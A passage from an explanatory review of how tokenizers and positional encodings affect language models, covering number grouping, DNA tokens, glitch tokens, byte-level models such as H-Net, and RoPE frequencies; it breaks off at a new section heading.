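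In tests of the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Singh and Strouse added commas to make the tokenizer group digits from the right. Accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. Other separators that produced the same grouping worked about as well, but separators that kept the left-hand grouping did not help, so the benefit came from the grouping.

Nearly all the lost accuracy came from problems whose answer had more digits than either number. With left-hand grouping, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of these right. When it gave a wrong answer of the right length, the first three digits were always correct and the fourth was always wrong. The fourth digit begins the answer's second token, where the groups no longer line up. Examples that prompted the model to repeat the problem with commas before answering restored almost all the lost accuracy.

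Developers have not settled on one method since then. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's recent open-weight models and newer Llama models have tokens for all numbers of up to three digits, while Qwen models use single digits. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o splits numbers into groups of three digits and Gemini 2.5 Pro splits them into single digits. They could not check Claude Sonnet 4.5 because Anthropic does not publish its tokenizer.

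The choice also affects how much a model has to work out at once. A model with three-digit tokens must determine all of "578" before it writes anything, while a model with single-digit tokens can write one digit at a time. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained small models to add three-digit numbers and varied the tokens for the question and the answer separately. Models that wrote one digit at a time learned more reliably, however the question was split. Models could still learn to write the whole answer at once, and the best of those with single-digit questions and one-token answers reached 98.9%.

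Probes could read all the digits of the answer in models that wrote it as one token. In models that wrote each digit separately, probes could usually read only the next digit. These models wrote the last digit first, so they never needed a carry from digits they had yet to write. When the digits were in the usual order, probes could partly read later digits too, presumably because the first digit can depend on carries from them.

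Changing the tokens can also remove a concept. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) describes models trained on six-digit addition. With three-digit tokens, the number vectors had a repeating pattern from which a probe could read the remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10. With one token for most six-digit numbers, no such pattern formed. A probe can also read the remainders for 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly from GPT-2's vectors, but it does no better than chance for 3 and 7, whose remainders can't be determined from a number's last digit alone. GPT-2's representation of numbers therefore follows decimal notation, a human convention, more closely than arithmetic.

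Unfamiliar digits cause larger problems than grouping. When Reddy and colleagues rewrote simple sums in 20 other numeral scripts, the accuracy of four large models fell by an average of about 66% to 87%. The same models correctly converted 77% to 92% of such numbers into ordinary digits. Accuracy improved most when the prompt listed which digit corresponded to which, so the models often had the necessary knowledge but didn't apply it unprompted. Accuracy was also lower for scripts that took more tokens per digit, even after the researchers controlled for the script itself.

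### Symbols and spaces in code

Code depends on symbols that are rare in prose. T5's tokenizer replaces both "{" and "}" with the same "unknown" token, so the model can't distinguish the start of a block of code from its end, and it can't write either bracket. Newer vocabularies usually avoid this problem by including all 256 byte values.

Extra spaces rarely matter in prose, but in Python the spaces at the start of a line determine whether it belongs to a loop or runs after the loop ends. A tokenizer that reduced every run of spaces to one would erase this distinction. A tokenizer with one token for four spaces and another for eight preserves it, but the model has to learn that the second token marks a line one level deeper. Giving each space its own token makes the depth explicit, but it also makes the token sequence much longer.

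Tables and maps drawn in text cause similar trouble because a symbol's meaning depends on its column. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a puzzle game in which each character stands for a wall, a box or the player. A tokenizer may merge several of these characters, or one character and the spaces beside it, into a single token. To locate anything, the model must then account for how many characters each token contains.

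Direct evidence about code is limited. All 14 models in *TokSuite* had trouble with changes to technical text such as LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, but the test used multiple-choice questions rather than programming tasks. Baeumel and colleagues expect a model that writes a name such as "getUserById" in one token to face a different learning problem from one that writes it in parts, but they have not tested this.

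### Tokens for DNA and proteins

DNA is a chain of four bases, written A, C, G and T. It has no spaces or punctuation, and *The DNA dialect*, a review of genomic models, notes that its functional regions often overlap. Pre-tokenization rules that split prose at spaces and punctuation therefore don't apply. According to *The Impact of Tokenizer Selection in Genomic Language Models*, developers have mainly tokenized DNA into single bases, groups of a fixed number of bases (*k*-mers), or BPE tokens.

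Tokens that group several bases can hide small mutations. A tokenizer with groups of three splits ATGGCCTTA into ATG, GCC and TTA. If a mutation adds one A at the front, the tokens become AAT, GGC, CTT and A, so every token has changed although the DNA differs by one base. With single-base tokens, the sequence gains one token. BPE's groups vary in length, but they can also hide which base has changed. Frequency may also be a poor guide to useful units in DNA, where a string can be frequent because it belongs to a stretch that the genome repeats many times.

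Recent comparisons mostly favour single bases over BPE. *DNA Language Models* (2026) tested two convolutional networks, U-Net and ConvNova, with both kinds of token. BPE lowered their scores on nearly every group of tasks and raised them slightly only for classifying viruses. On ten tasks about chemical marks that affect gene activity, U-Net's average fell from 47.07 to 35.15 and ConvNova's from 55.03 to 52.40, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. ConvNova's score fell by about 20 points on predicting where proteins that control genes bind to mouse DNA.

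These networks are not transformers, which may limit how far the result applies. *GENEB* (2026) compared released transformers of the same general type. A single-base model trained on human DNA beat two BPE models by 0.033 and 0.038 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In five pairs of models trained on several species, the BPE and *k*-mer models scored within 0.02 of each other. The paired models are separate releases and may differ in more than their tokenizers, so this evidence is weaker.

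Vocabulary sizes from prose don't carry over to DNA, even when models use BPE. *In Search of Lost DNA Sequence Pretraining* (2026) found the best results for BPE with a vocabulary of only 256 entries.

The disadvantage of single-base tokens is that they make sequences long. *DNACHUNKER* (2026) measured the computation that models of equal size needed to process 16,000 bases. Single-base tokens needed 17.6 times as much as the study's own learned grouping, and BPE needed 1.58 times as much, so single bases needed about 11 times as much as BPE. *DNATokenizer* (2026) notes that single bases suit designs such as HyenaDNA and Evo 2, which process long sequences more efficiently than standard attention.

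The same choice arises with proteins, which are chains built mostly from 20 kinds of amino acid, each written as one letter. Changing a single amino acid can alter what the protein does, and a token that covers several letters hides which one changed, just as the token "berry" hides its "r"s.

### Vocabulary entries without a meaning

In all these cases, the model learns something about a token but has no direct access to its parts. Glitch tokens are the opposite failure, in which the vocabulary includes a whole string but the model has learned almost nothing about it.

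A well-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username. When researchers asked text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, to repeat it, the model answered "Distribute". According to Singh and Strouse, the probable cause is that such strings were frequent in the text used to build the tokenizer, so they became single tokens, but were presumably missing from the model's training text. Their input vectors would then have stayed close to their random starting values.

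A model may have learned about the thing a glitch token names. When asked about "TheNitrome", text-davinci-003 began to describe curry. When researchers added a space to make "The Nitrome", it correctly described a computer game developer. Adding the space changed the tokens, which gave the model access to what it had learned.

Reasoning is unlikely to solve this problem, because a model can't spell out a token whose vector holds no useful information. Developers can fix it by building the vocabulary from text that resembles the model's training text, or by removing entries that rarely appear in the training text. Undertrained entries for languages with little training text, such as Tamil, may be a milder form of the same problem.

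### Limits and costs

Tokenizers can remove distinctions that the model cannot recover with any amount of further work, as T5's does with curly brackets. Other distinctions are recoverable, but the model needs more steps or makes more errors. For current large models, the letters hidden inside tokens are mostly recoverable in this way.

The best evidence comes from Hou and colleagues, who compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The table shows how often each model gave an exactly correct answer, with the number of tokens it used in brackets:

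| Task | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converting DNA, RNA and protein strings | 77% (485) | 85% (3,150) | 32% (55) | 97% (2,358) |
| Writing and reading ciphers | 30% (814) | 43% (14,971) | 25% (554) | 40% (10,103) |

On another task, the models had to reconstruct a text from a record of keystrokes that included deletions. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4 never succeeded, while DeepSeek-R1 was right 94% of the time and GPT-5 every time. GPT-4 and GPT-5 differ in many ways, but DeepSeek developed V3 and R1 from the same base model, so a better vocabulary can't explain R1's advantage. In its written reasoning, R1 splits tokens into characters before working on them.

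The ciphers show that reliability can remain a problem. GPT-5's answers were 96% similar to the correct ones on average, but only 40% were exactly right. Small errors accumulate in long strings. A model that gets each character right 99% of the time, independently of the others, would get all of a 100-character string right only about 37% of the time.

Working around the tokenizer this way also requires a capable model and a large enough reasoning budget. A reasoning model with 32 billion parameters got only 2% of the biological strings right. Giving OpenAI's o4-mini a smaller reasoning budget lowered its score on ciphers from 38% to 14%. Beyond some point, however, longer reasoning made results worse.

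Some of these steps would be necessary with any tokenizer. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tested problems such as deciding which of two symbols occurs more often in a list. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to chance as the lists grew. With reasoning, its accuracy was almost perfect, but the number of tokens it used rose in proportion to the length of the list. A model therefore probably needs intermediate steps to count the letters of a word even after it has spelled the word.

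Code can remove most of the difficulty that tokenization causes. A model with a programming tool can count the letter "r" in "strawberry" without knowing the spelling, by copying the word into a one-line program that works on characters. It can also use code for long sums. Frontier models now solve research-level problems in mathematics, so the way they split digits has not prevented mathematical reasoning, but it still makes arithmetic take more computation when they work without tools. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager et al., 2025) found that frontier models used excessive numbers of reasoning tokens on basic calculations, and that splitting numbers into several tokens made this worse.

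A model that only classifies DNA sequences can't write intermediate steps or run programs to work around poorly chosen units. Its designers have to choose suitable units before training and accept the extra computation that longer sequences require.

Designers can also give a language model the missing letters directly. Rabe and colleagues added information about each token's bytes to its input vector, without changing the number of tokens. In a model with about 800 million parameters, this raised accuracy at counting letters from 12.6% to 27.4% and at naming the letter in a given position from 10.3% to 16.2%. With or without the byte information, the model could not reverse a word and usually wrote it forwards instead.

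## Models that read bytes and find their own units

A model with an ordinary tokenizer can't show whether words are useful units in themselves, because pre-tokenization has already split its text at spaces. Byte-level models are a better test, because nothing in their input sets the space apart from any other byte. If such a model still learns to treat words as units, the tokenizer can't be the only reason other models do.

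Some byte-level models group bytes in an explicit step. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) presents the best known of these, H-Net, which learns where to divide text while it learns to predict it. Other byte-level models are ordinary transformers that process every byte in every layer, so researchers have to look for units in their internal states.

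### How H-Net divides a text

H-Net has a small encoder, a large main network and a small decoder. The encoder and decoder process every byte. The main network, which has most of the parameters, processes only one vector per chunk. For "I drink tea." the steps are:

1. **Encoding.** The encoder computes a hidden state for each of the twelve bytes. Its layers carry earlier context forward in a state of fixed size instead of attending to every earlier position, which is cheaper for long sequences.
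2. **Boundary scores.** A router compares each byte's hidden state with the one before it. The less similar they are, the higher the score.
3. **Compression.** Every byte that scores at least 0.5 starts a new chunk, as does the first byte of the text. H-Net keeps the hidden states at these positions and drops the others. If the two spaces and the full stop score highly, the chunks are "I", " drink", " tea" and ".", which are also a typical tokenizer's pieces.
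4. **Main network.** A transformer processes the four remaining vectors as it would process four tokens.
5. **Expansion.** H-Net copies each output to all the byte positions in its chunk and adds the encoder's hidden states, which still contain the spelling. The decoder then predicts the next byte at every position.

The boundary score for the byte at position *t* is

p_t = ½ (1 − cos(q_t, k_{t−1}))

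where q_t and k_{t−1} are learned transformations of the two hidden states. A cosine of 0.8 gives a score of 0.1, and a cosine of −0.6 gives 0.8.

Training adjusts a model in small steps, but a byte either starts a chunk or doesn't. H-Net therefore blends each chunk's output with the previous chunk's, in proportion to the boundary score. A chunk with a score of 1 keeps its own output, and one with a score of 0.5 gets an even mixture of the two. A slight change in the score then changes the predictions slightly, so training can improve the boundaries.

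Without further guidance, H-Net might start a chunk at nearly every byte, which saves no computation, or at too few. Hwang and colleagues therefore chose a target length of *N* bytes per chunk and added a penalty:

penalty = N/(N−1) × [(N−1)FG + (1−F)(1−G)]

*F* is the share of bytes that start a chunk and *G* is the average score. With *N* = 6, the penalty is 6 if every byte starts a chunk, 1.2 if none does, and 1 if *F* and *G* are both one sixth. The penalty had a small weight, 0.03, and the chunks were about 4.8 bytes long instead of 6.

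The main network can itself be an H-Net. A two-stage model of this kind groups its chunks into larger chunks.

### Where the boundaries fall

After training on English web text, the one-stage H-Net started most of its chunks at spaces. The two-stage model also joined some words into larger chunks, including "the backbone" and "such as". When Hwang and colleagues deleted spaces from a passage, the model often still divided it between words, so it was not reacting only to the space byte.

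For English, these learned boundaries worked no better than a simple rule that always starts a chunk at spaces and similar bytes. Hwang and colleagues trained a version with that rule, using the same training text and about the same computation. It reached 0.726 bits per byte, and the one-stage model with learned boundaries reached 0.728. In smaller models, both methods scored 0.755, while cutting every six bytes regardless of content scored 0.780. Basing boundaries on the text therefore helped, but in English the router mostly learned the rule that tokenizer designers already write by hand.

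### Chinese, code and DNA

Rules based on spaces should work less well where spaces are absent or mean something else. The table gives bits per byte for the larger model size. Lower is better, and only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Model | English | Chinese | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with BPE tokens | 0.730 | 0.740 | 0.338 |
| H-Net, chunks start at spaces | 0.726 | 0.748 | 0.316 |
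| H-Net, two stages of learned chunks | 0.715 | 0.703 | 0.316 |

In Chinese, learned chunks lowered bits per byte by about 6% relative to the space rule, compared with 1.5% in English. On a Chinese test of working out what a pronoun refers to, the two-stage model with learned chunks got 66.3% right, compared with 62.9% for the model with the space rule and 59.9% for the BPE transformer. Part of this advantage may come from having two stages, since the model with the space rule had only one.

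On code, both H-Nets clearly beat the BPE transformer, but learned boundaries scored almost the same as the space rule (0.3161 against 0.3163). White space in code often marks structure, so splitting at spaces already divides the code in useful places.

On human DNA, H-Net predicted as well as models that read single bases, using about 3.6 times less data. But the H-Nets had 64 and 66 million parameters and the other models had 29 and 33 million, which could account for some of the gain. H-Net's target chunk length was three bases, which is also the length of a codon, the unit of DNA that specifies one amino acid. Chunks of about that length would therefore not show that the model had discovered codons.

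### Word-like positions in plain transformers

H-Net has to form some kind of chunks because its design includes a chunking step. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained byte-level transformers without one, along with matching subword models, at sizes from 200 million to 3 billion parameters.

Researchers had a byte model with a billion parameters copy strings of English words with the spaces removed. As the model wrote each copy, attention in its middle layers concentrated on a few positions in the original, near the ends of words. Several consecutive bytes of the copy would attend to the same position. This resembles detokenization in subword models, except that the byte model was combining single letters instead of tokens.

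Attention patterns don't show whether the gathered information is enough for the model to work with. To test this, Wang and colleagues divided text into chunks of about four bytes, averaged the hidden states within each chunk, and ran some layers on the averages alone, without retraining the model. Averaging in early layers severely hurt performance, but seven late layers out of 28 could run on the averages with little loss on several tasks.

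This is good evidence that the late layers don't need a separate state for every byte. It is weaker evidence about words, because a separate byte model with 200 million parameters determined the chunks. The same procedure badly damaged the subword model at nearly every depth, but that comparison is not quite fair because four subword tokens cover about 18 bytes, so pooling them merges about three words instead of a few letters.

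Reading bytes helps models with spelling. On CUTE, which tests whether models can use the spelling of words, the byte model with a billion parameters scored 99.6% and its subword counterpart 76.4%. Even the smallest byte model (99.2%) did far better than the largest subword model (80.8%). All of them were also trained on similar tasks after their main training, so the scores show how easily a model can learn to manipulate letters when it reads them directly, not how well it would do without that extra training.

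The byte models predicted text better than the subword models when both had the same number of parameters, reaching lower bits per byte even though a subword model has the lower score before training. The subword models were better when both used the same amount of computation. A subword token covered 4.56 bytes on average, so a byte model uses several times more computation on the same text.

The extra computation seems to explain most of the byte models' advantage. When Wang and colleagues ran text through a subword model's layers four times instead of once, most of the gap in bits per byte closed, and the subword model answered more questions correctly than the byte model.

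The byte models also received some help with grouping. Their input at each position included vectors for the last five, six, seven and eight bytes, looked up in tables with 131,072 entries in all. These vectors make strings about as long as an English word easy to recognise, but the strings overlap and don't mark where words end.

### Adding the benefits of subwords one at a time

If byte models can form their own word-like units, what do subword tokens contribute besides shorter sequences? In *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training*, Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle (2026) added the supposed benefits of subwords one at a time to a byte-level model with 1.7 billion parameters. They took the subword boundaries from Llama 3's tokenizer and trained on English web text.

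| Supposed benefit | How they imitated it | Effect on prediction |
|---|---|---|
| More vocabulary parameters | 71 million extra parameters for short byte strings | Small gain |
| More text for the same computation | Four bytes at each position for the first half of training | Large gain that lasted |
| Knowing where subwords start | A mark on the first byte of each subword | Gain that lasted after they removed the marks |
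| Knowing where subwords end | A mark on the last byte of each subword | Larger gain, which did not last |
| Distances counted in subwords | The same position number for all bytes in a subword | Gain that did not last |
| Loss averaged over subwords | A different weighting of the same loss | Very little |
| Predicting a whole subword at once | Subword outputs for the first half of training | Worse than predicting bytes |

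The gain from seeing more text does not depend on linguistic structure. Gigant and colleagues added the vectors of every four consecutive bytes, regardless of word boundaries, so the model read four times as much text for the same computation. After they switched back to single bytes, the model soon overtook one that had read single bytes throughout. Much of the benefit of subwords in training therefore seems to come from processing text faster.

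End marks help because they leak information about text the model has yet to predict. For example, if " drink" is a token in "I drink tea", the "k" carries an end mark and the "n" does not. Llama 3's tokenizer never extends a token into the space that follows a word, so a space can come only after a marked byte. The missing mark on "n" therefore rules out a space as the next byte, while the mark on "k" makes one likely. The tokenizer needs the later text to place these marks. Ordinary subword models get a similar hint, because the choice of a token also depends on the letters after it.

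Start marks mostly depend on text the model has already read, such as the space that begins " drink", so the model can learn to find subword starts itself. Having the marks early in training may help it learn this, which would explain why the benefit lasted after the marks were removed. An end mark often depends on the next byte, which the model has not yet read, so a model that relies on end marks cannot replace them.

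Start marks can also leak some information about later bytes. The ten-merge tokenizer described earlier makes "newest" a single token but splits "newer" into "new", "e" and "r", so a start mark on the second "e" rules out "newest". This leak cannot explain the lasting benefit, because the model no longer had the marks when Gigant and colleagues measured that benefit.

Counting distances in subwords gives the model much the same information as start marks, since the position number goes up whenever a new subword begins. These distances helped while the model had them but gave no clear advantage once they were removed, so the model apparently learns more from an explicit mark than from a change in distances.

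Predicting whole subwords may have failed because it gives the model fewer predictions to learn from. The model made one at the end of each subword, or about one for every 4.75 bytes, instead of one for every byte. Gigant and colleagues had expected subword prediction to help because training models to predict several tokens at once has improved them in other work.

The lasting effect of start marks is the best evidence here that word-like units help a model learn. That evidence comes from one language, in which subwords often match meaningful parts of words, and from marks based on a single tokenizer. Training with marks at arbitrary places would show how much of the benefit depends on their position.

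### Whether words are natural units

Byte-level models have no words built in, yet word-like units appear in them. These results support the conclusion that a model can acquire such units from text without a tokenizer, but they don't establish that words are natural units for anything that learns language.

The spaces in the training text already marked a human division into words. H-Net and the byte transformers could both find words in strings without spaces, but only after training on huge amounts of English with spaces. An English reader can also divide "thebackbone" because they already know both words. A stricter test would train the models on text without spaces and check whether the boundaries still fell between words.

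Chinese comes closer to this test because its writers don't use spaces. The two-stage H-Net's larger chunks averaged 5.8 bytes in Chinese, or about two characters, and many Chinese words are two characters long. But average length is poor evidence that the chunks match words, since a two-character chunk can easily join the end of one word to the start of the next.

Designers also partly determine the size of the units. Hwang and colleagues set a target of 6 bytes for the one-stage model, which matches the 6.0-byte average for English cut at spaces and similar bytes. Dang, Nakagawa and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model*, describe this target as a sensitive setting that designers have to tune by hand. Their version of H-Net raises the target from 5 to 6.5 bytes during training.

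How close a model's average chunk length comes to its target depends on the weight of the penalty. In *SOMBRERO*, Neitemeier, Serra and colleagues (2026) trained an H-Net with a target of 5 bytes per chunk. Its chunks averaged 3.95 bytes at the original weight of 0.03 and 4.97 bytes at a weight of 1. The fact that H-Net's chunks are about as long as words is therefore weak evidence that they correspond to words. The positions of the boundaries are better evidence, because the penalty affects how many there are but not where they go.

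The next byte may be hard to predict at all of these positions. In Wang and colleagues' byte model, the prediction loss was below 0.1 bits for 57% of bytes and above 4 bits for 7%, and the high-loss bytes were concentrated near the boundaries of the model's local units. The first letter of a word is often harder to guess than the last few. A model with limited computation benefits from using its main network where prediction is hard, which in English is usually at the start of a word.

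Neitemeier and colleagues turned this idea into a measure, which they call boundary enrichment:

enrichment = average surprise at chunk starts / average surprise at all positions

The surprise at a position is the number of bits needed to predict the next byte, so boundaries placed without regard to difficulty score about 1. Their H-Net scored only 1.19. Its chunks tended to start at the first letter of a word instead of at the space before it, so for "drink" the main network's new output arrived too late to help predict the "d" and helped predict the "r" instead. Hwang and colleagues had found that their one-stage model tended to place boundaries at spaces, so models with the same design can learn different boundaries.

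SOMBRERO is a modified H-Net with an extra training signal that raises the boundary score wherever the next byte is hard for the model to predict. Its enrichment was 3.04, and it mostly started chunks at spaces. It also lowered bits per byte from 0.670 to 0.657, though most of the improvement came from a change in how the model blends neighbouring chunks.

SOMBRERO's behaviour on artificial strings suggests that its units are stretches of predictable text, which are not always words. Given "123456789" over and over, it soon began new chunks only where a digit was missing. It behaved similarly on the alphabet.

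Better boundaries also mattered less in larger models. With 2.2 billion parameters, SOMBRERO still had higher enrichment than H-Net (3.1 against 2.0), but the two models were almost equal in bits per byte (0.6128 against 0.6126). Boundaries that ignore the text do hurt performance. A version of the smaller model that cut every five bytes scored 0.889 bits per byte. But if two different sets of boundaries work equally well, neither can be the only natural way to divide the text.

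A byte-level model can also learn to copy an existing tokenizer. Bolmo's developers converted it from a subword model to a byte-level one and trained it to reproduce the original tokenizer's boundaries. Haltiuk (2026), in *Disentangling Language Modeling and Boundaries*, found that Bolmo's boundaries barely differ from the tokenizer's. Word-like chunks in Bolmo are therefore not evidence that words are natural units.

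*H-NET++* (Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama, 2025) compared the boundaries of an extended H-Net with those that people had marked in 2,000 Persian sentences between morphemes, the meaningful parts of words. The extended model scored 73.8% on F1, which combines precision and recall, and a plain H-Net scored 68.4%.

Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama say that their model learned these boundaries without explicit supervision, but its training rewarded it for matching the morpheme boundaries that a rule-based program had found. The plain H-Net lacked their additions, so its score is better evidence that a model can learn these boundaries without supervision.

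Persian spelling also marks many of the boundaries. Just as English writers put spaces between words, Persian writers often put an invisible character, the zero-width non-joiner, between the parts of a word, for example between *ketāb* ("book") and the plural ending *-hā*. About 89% of the documents contained this character, and the extended model had a special signal for it.

The extended model did much worse on other languages without further training. It scored 68.2% on Dari, a variety of Persian with the same script, but 45.3% on Tajik, a close relative written in Cyrillic, and 38.9% on Turkish. Tajik shares much of its grammar with Persian but almost none of its bytes. The model had largely learned the Persian spellings of morphemes, so it could not recognise similar ones in another script.

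## How position is encoded and what it assumes about word order

A transformer's attention step does not account for token order, so designers usually add a positional encoding. The encoding can build in assumptions about language, for example that nearby words matter more than distant ones.

### Why attention needs a position signal

At each position, an attention head computes a query vector *q* and a key vector *k* from the hidden state. The dot product of the query at position *i* and the key at position *j* gives a score, and the head turns its scores into weights that add up to 1:

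score(i, j) = q_i · k_j

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σ_l exp(score(i, l))

The attention scores depend on the vectors' contents, not their positions. If "dog" and "man" swap places in "The dog bit the man.", the attention weight from the full stop to each word stays the same, and so does the first layer's output at the full stop.

Models that read from left to right still get some information about order, because each position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. When such a model processes "bit", it can use "dog" in one sentence and "man" in the other, so the two hidden states differ and later layers can use the difference. In principle, a model can work out every token's position this way.

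Repeated tokens show the limits of this information. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, prove that a model without a position signal gives the same output at every position if the whole input is one repeated token. All the vectors are identical, so averaging two gives the same result as averaging two hundred.

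### Three ways to encode position

The original transformer of 2017 used absolute encodings, which add a vector for each position to the token's input vector. For position *p* and vectors of length *d*, the values are

PE(p, 2i) = sin(p / 10000^(2i/d))

PE(p, 2i+1) = cos(p / 10000^(2i/d))

Sinusoidal encodings represent each position with a different mixture of fast and slow sine and cosine waves. Some later models, including GPT-3, learn a vector for each position instead. Both are absolute encodings, which don't favour nearby tokens but build in the assumption that a token's place in the whole text is informative. Yet deleting an opening paragraph changes the position of every later token and hardly any of the grammar.

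Absolute position encodings work badly on texts longer than those in training. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, trained a model with sine-wave encodings on stretches of 512 tokens. Its predictions stopped improving about 20 tokens beyond that length and got worse after about 50. A learned table of position vectors has none for positions beyond its last entry.

Their alternative, ALiBi (Attention with Linear Biases), adds nothing to the input vectors. It lowers each score in proportion to distance:

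score(i, j) = q_i · k_j − m(i − j)

The slope *m* differs between heads. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. Because attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, a token *r* positions back gets e^(−mr) times the weight of an equally good match at the current position. At ten tokens back, this factor is 0.007 for the head with the steepest slope and 0.96 for the head with the gentlest, which still has a factor of 0.02 at a thousand tokens. ALiBi therefore assumes that recent tokens matter more, but to a different degree in each head.

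The designer builds this bias in by setting the slopes, which training never changes. Google's T5 model instead adds a learned number to the score for each distance, with large distances sharing numbers, so any preference for nearby tokens has to come from the training text.

Most current models use rotary encodings, or RoPE. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow on a plane. It then rotates the arrow by an angle equal to the token's position times a frequency θ. The frequencies usually follow the formula

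θ_m = 10000^(−2(m−1)/d), for m = 1, …, d/2

and range from 1 radian per token to about 1/10,000 (a full turn is about 6.28 radians). Moving both tokens along by the same amount rotates both arrows equally, so only the distance *r* = *i* − *j* affects the score. One pair contributes

‖q‖ ‖k‖ cos(θr − φ)

where φ is the angle from the query arrow to the key arrow before rotation. For two arrows of length 1 that start out pointing the same way (φ = 0), the contributions are:

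| Frequency | Distance 3 | Distance 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast (θ = 1) | cos(3) = −0.99 | cos(1,000) = 0.56 |
| Slow (θ = 1/10,000) | cos(0.0003) = 1.00 | cos(0.1) = 0.995 |

The fast pair changes sharply from one token to the next, but by distance 1,000 it has completed about 159 rotations, so on its own it can't distinguish near from far. The slow pair contributes almost the same amount at both distances.

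RoPE assumes that relative distance matters and absolute position does not. Its inventors argued that it also weakens attention to distant tokens, and many later researchers repeated this claim. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, showed that RoPE doesn't necessarily have this effect. The inventors' argument assumes that the query and key already point the same way. For random queries and keys, the average score is zero at every distance. Barbero and colleagues also proved that for any query and any distance, some key gives the highest score at exactly that distance. In the example, setting φ to 3 moves the fast pair's peak to distance 3. RoPE therefore allows a model to learn a preference for nearby tokens but doesn't impose one.

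All these schemes count in tokens, so the tokenizer affects them too. Amharic takes 6.76 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o's tokenizer, so a word that is 10 tokens back in English would be about 68 tokens back in Amharic. An ALiBi head with a slope of 1/16 would then multiply that word's weight by 0.015 instead of 0.54. The effect in practice may be smaller than these figures suggest, because a model could compensate by relying on heads with smaller slopes, and counting distances in subwords gave the byte-level models described earlier no lasting advantage.

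### What RoPE's frequencies do

Trained models use RoPE's frequencies very unevenly. Barbero and colleagues measured the average length of the query and key vectors at each frequency in Gemma 7B, since very short vectors add almost nothing to an attention score. The slow frequencies had by far the longest vectors. A few heads instead used the fastest frequencies to attend to a fixed position, such as the previous token, whatever that token was. The researchers also proved that a head without any position signal can't do this reliably, because it can't distinguish repeated tokens.

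They proposed that fast frequencies carry position and slow ones carry meaning. A head that looks for a matching word needs a score that stays the same at any distance, and a slow frequency comes close to providing one. Over a long enough text, however, even a slow arrow turns far enough to spoil the match. They therefore trained models with 2 billion parameters in which the slowest quarter of the pairs did not rotate at all. The table gives perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on two datasets:

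| Position signal | Wiki | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RoPE | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| RoPE without the slowest quarter | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| RoPE without the fastest quarter | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| None | 4.859 | 6.643 |

Removing the slowest rotations did not hurt performance, as the proposal predicts. But it improved performance by only 0.5% on one dataset and hardly at all on the other, and removing the fastest rotations made little difference either.

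*How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie, 2026) disputes the division of frequencies into those that carry position and those that carry meaning. A slow frequency changes the attention score more gradually with distance, so it can still carry position on a larger scale. The paper argues that the training data determines which frequencies a model uses. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, all frequencies contributed about equally before training, but the slow ones dominated afterwards. The pattern was much the same for general instructions and mathematics problems, so the reliance on slow frequencies is learned and stored in the model's weights.

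Their theory starts from how well a frequency separates a token at distance *r* from one at distance 0, which they measure as 1 − cos(θr). This value rises until θr reaches π and then falls, so beyond that point two different distances can look the same. If the useful information lies within *W* tokens, the best choice is the fastest frequency that stays unambiguous over that range:

θ = π / W

For a range of 32 tokens, this gives about 0.1 radians per token, and for 2,048 tokens about 0.0015.

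The formula was tested by training small models on artificial sequences made of blocks. Each block had one underlying value, with random noise added to each token. The task was always to retrieve the token 16 places back, and only the block length changed. The models' typical frequency was 3.02 divided by the block length, close to the predicted π divided by the block length. In models trained on generated school mathematics problems, longer problems also led to lower frequencies. Ordinary text mixes dependencies of many lengths, so the theory predicts that a range of frequencies will be useful for it, rather than a single best one.

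Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) took another approach to settling the dispute in *LeRoPE* by letting training choose the frequencies. In models with 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters, training pushed the slowest frequencies almost to zero. Pairs at these frequencies are almost unaffected by distance, as Barbero and colleagues' account would suggest. But one fairly slow frequency strongly encoded position and lowered scores as distance grew. It completed a full turn in about 2.2 times the length of the training texts. Wu and colleagues' formula predicts a full turn in 2*W* tokens, which is twice the training length if useful information can be anywhere in the text. Slow frequencies can therefore encode position, so the simple division between fast and slow frequencies is probably wrong.

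This result also shows that a model can learn a penalty on distance much like the one ALiBi builds in. At the largest size, an ordinary RoPE model with hand-chosen frequencies needed only 3.4% more computation to predict as well as one that had learned its frequencies.

Methods for extending RoPE to longer texts can suit prose better than other data. Position interpolation, one such method, divides all the frequencies by the same factor. With a factor of 2, a distance of 2,000 tokens produces the rotation that 1,000 tokens produced in training. This should work if longer texts are roughly stretched versions of shorter ones, and Wu and colleagues found signs that natural language has this property. A list of sums lacks this property, because adding more sums doesn't make each one longer. When they tested Llama 2 7B with position interpolation on such lists, the model got some answers right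 beyond its usual limit of 4,096 tokens, but its accuracy fell across the whole range of lengths.

### Removing the position signal after training

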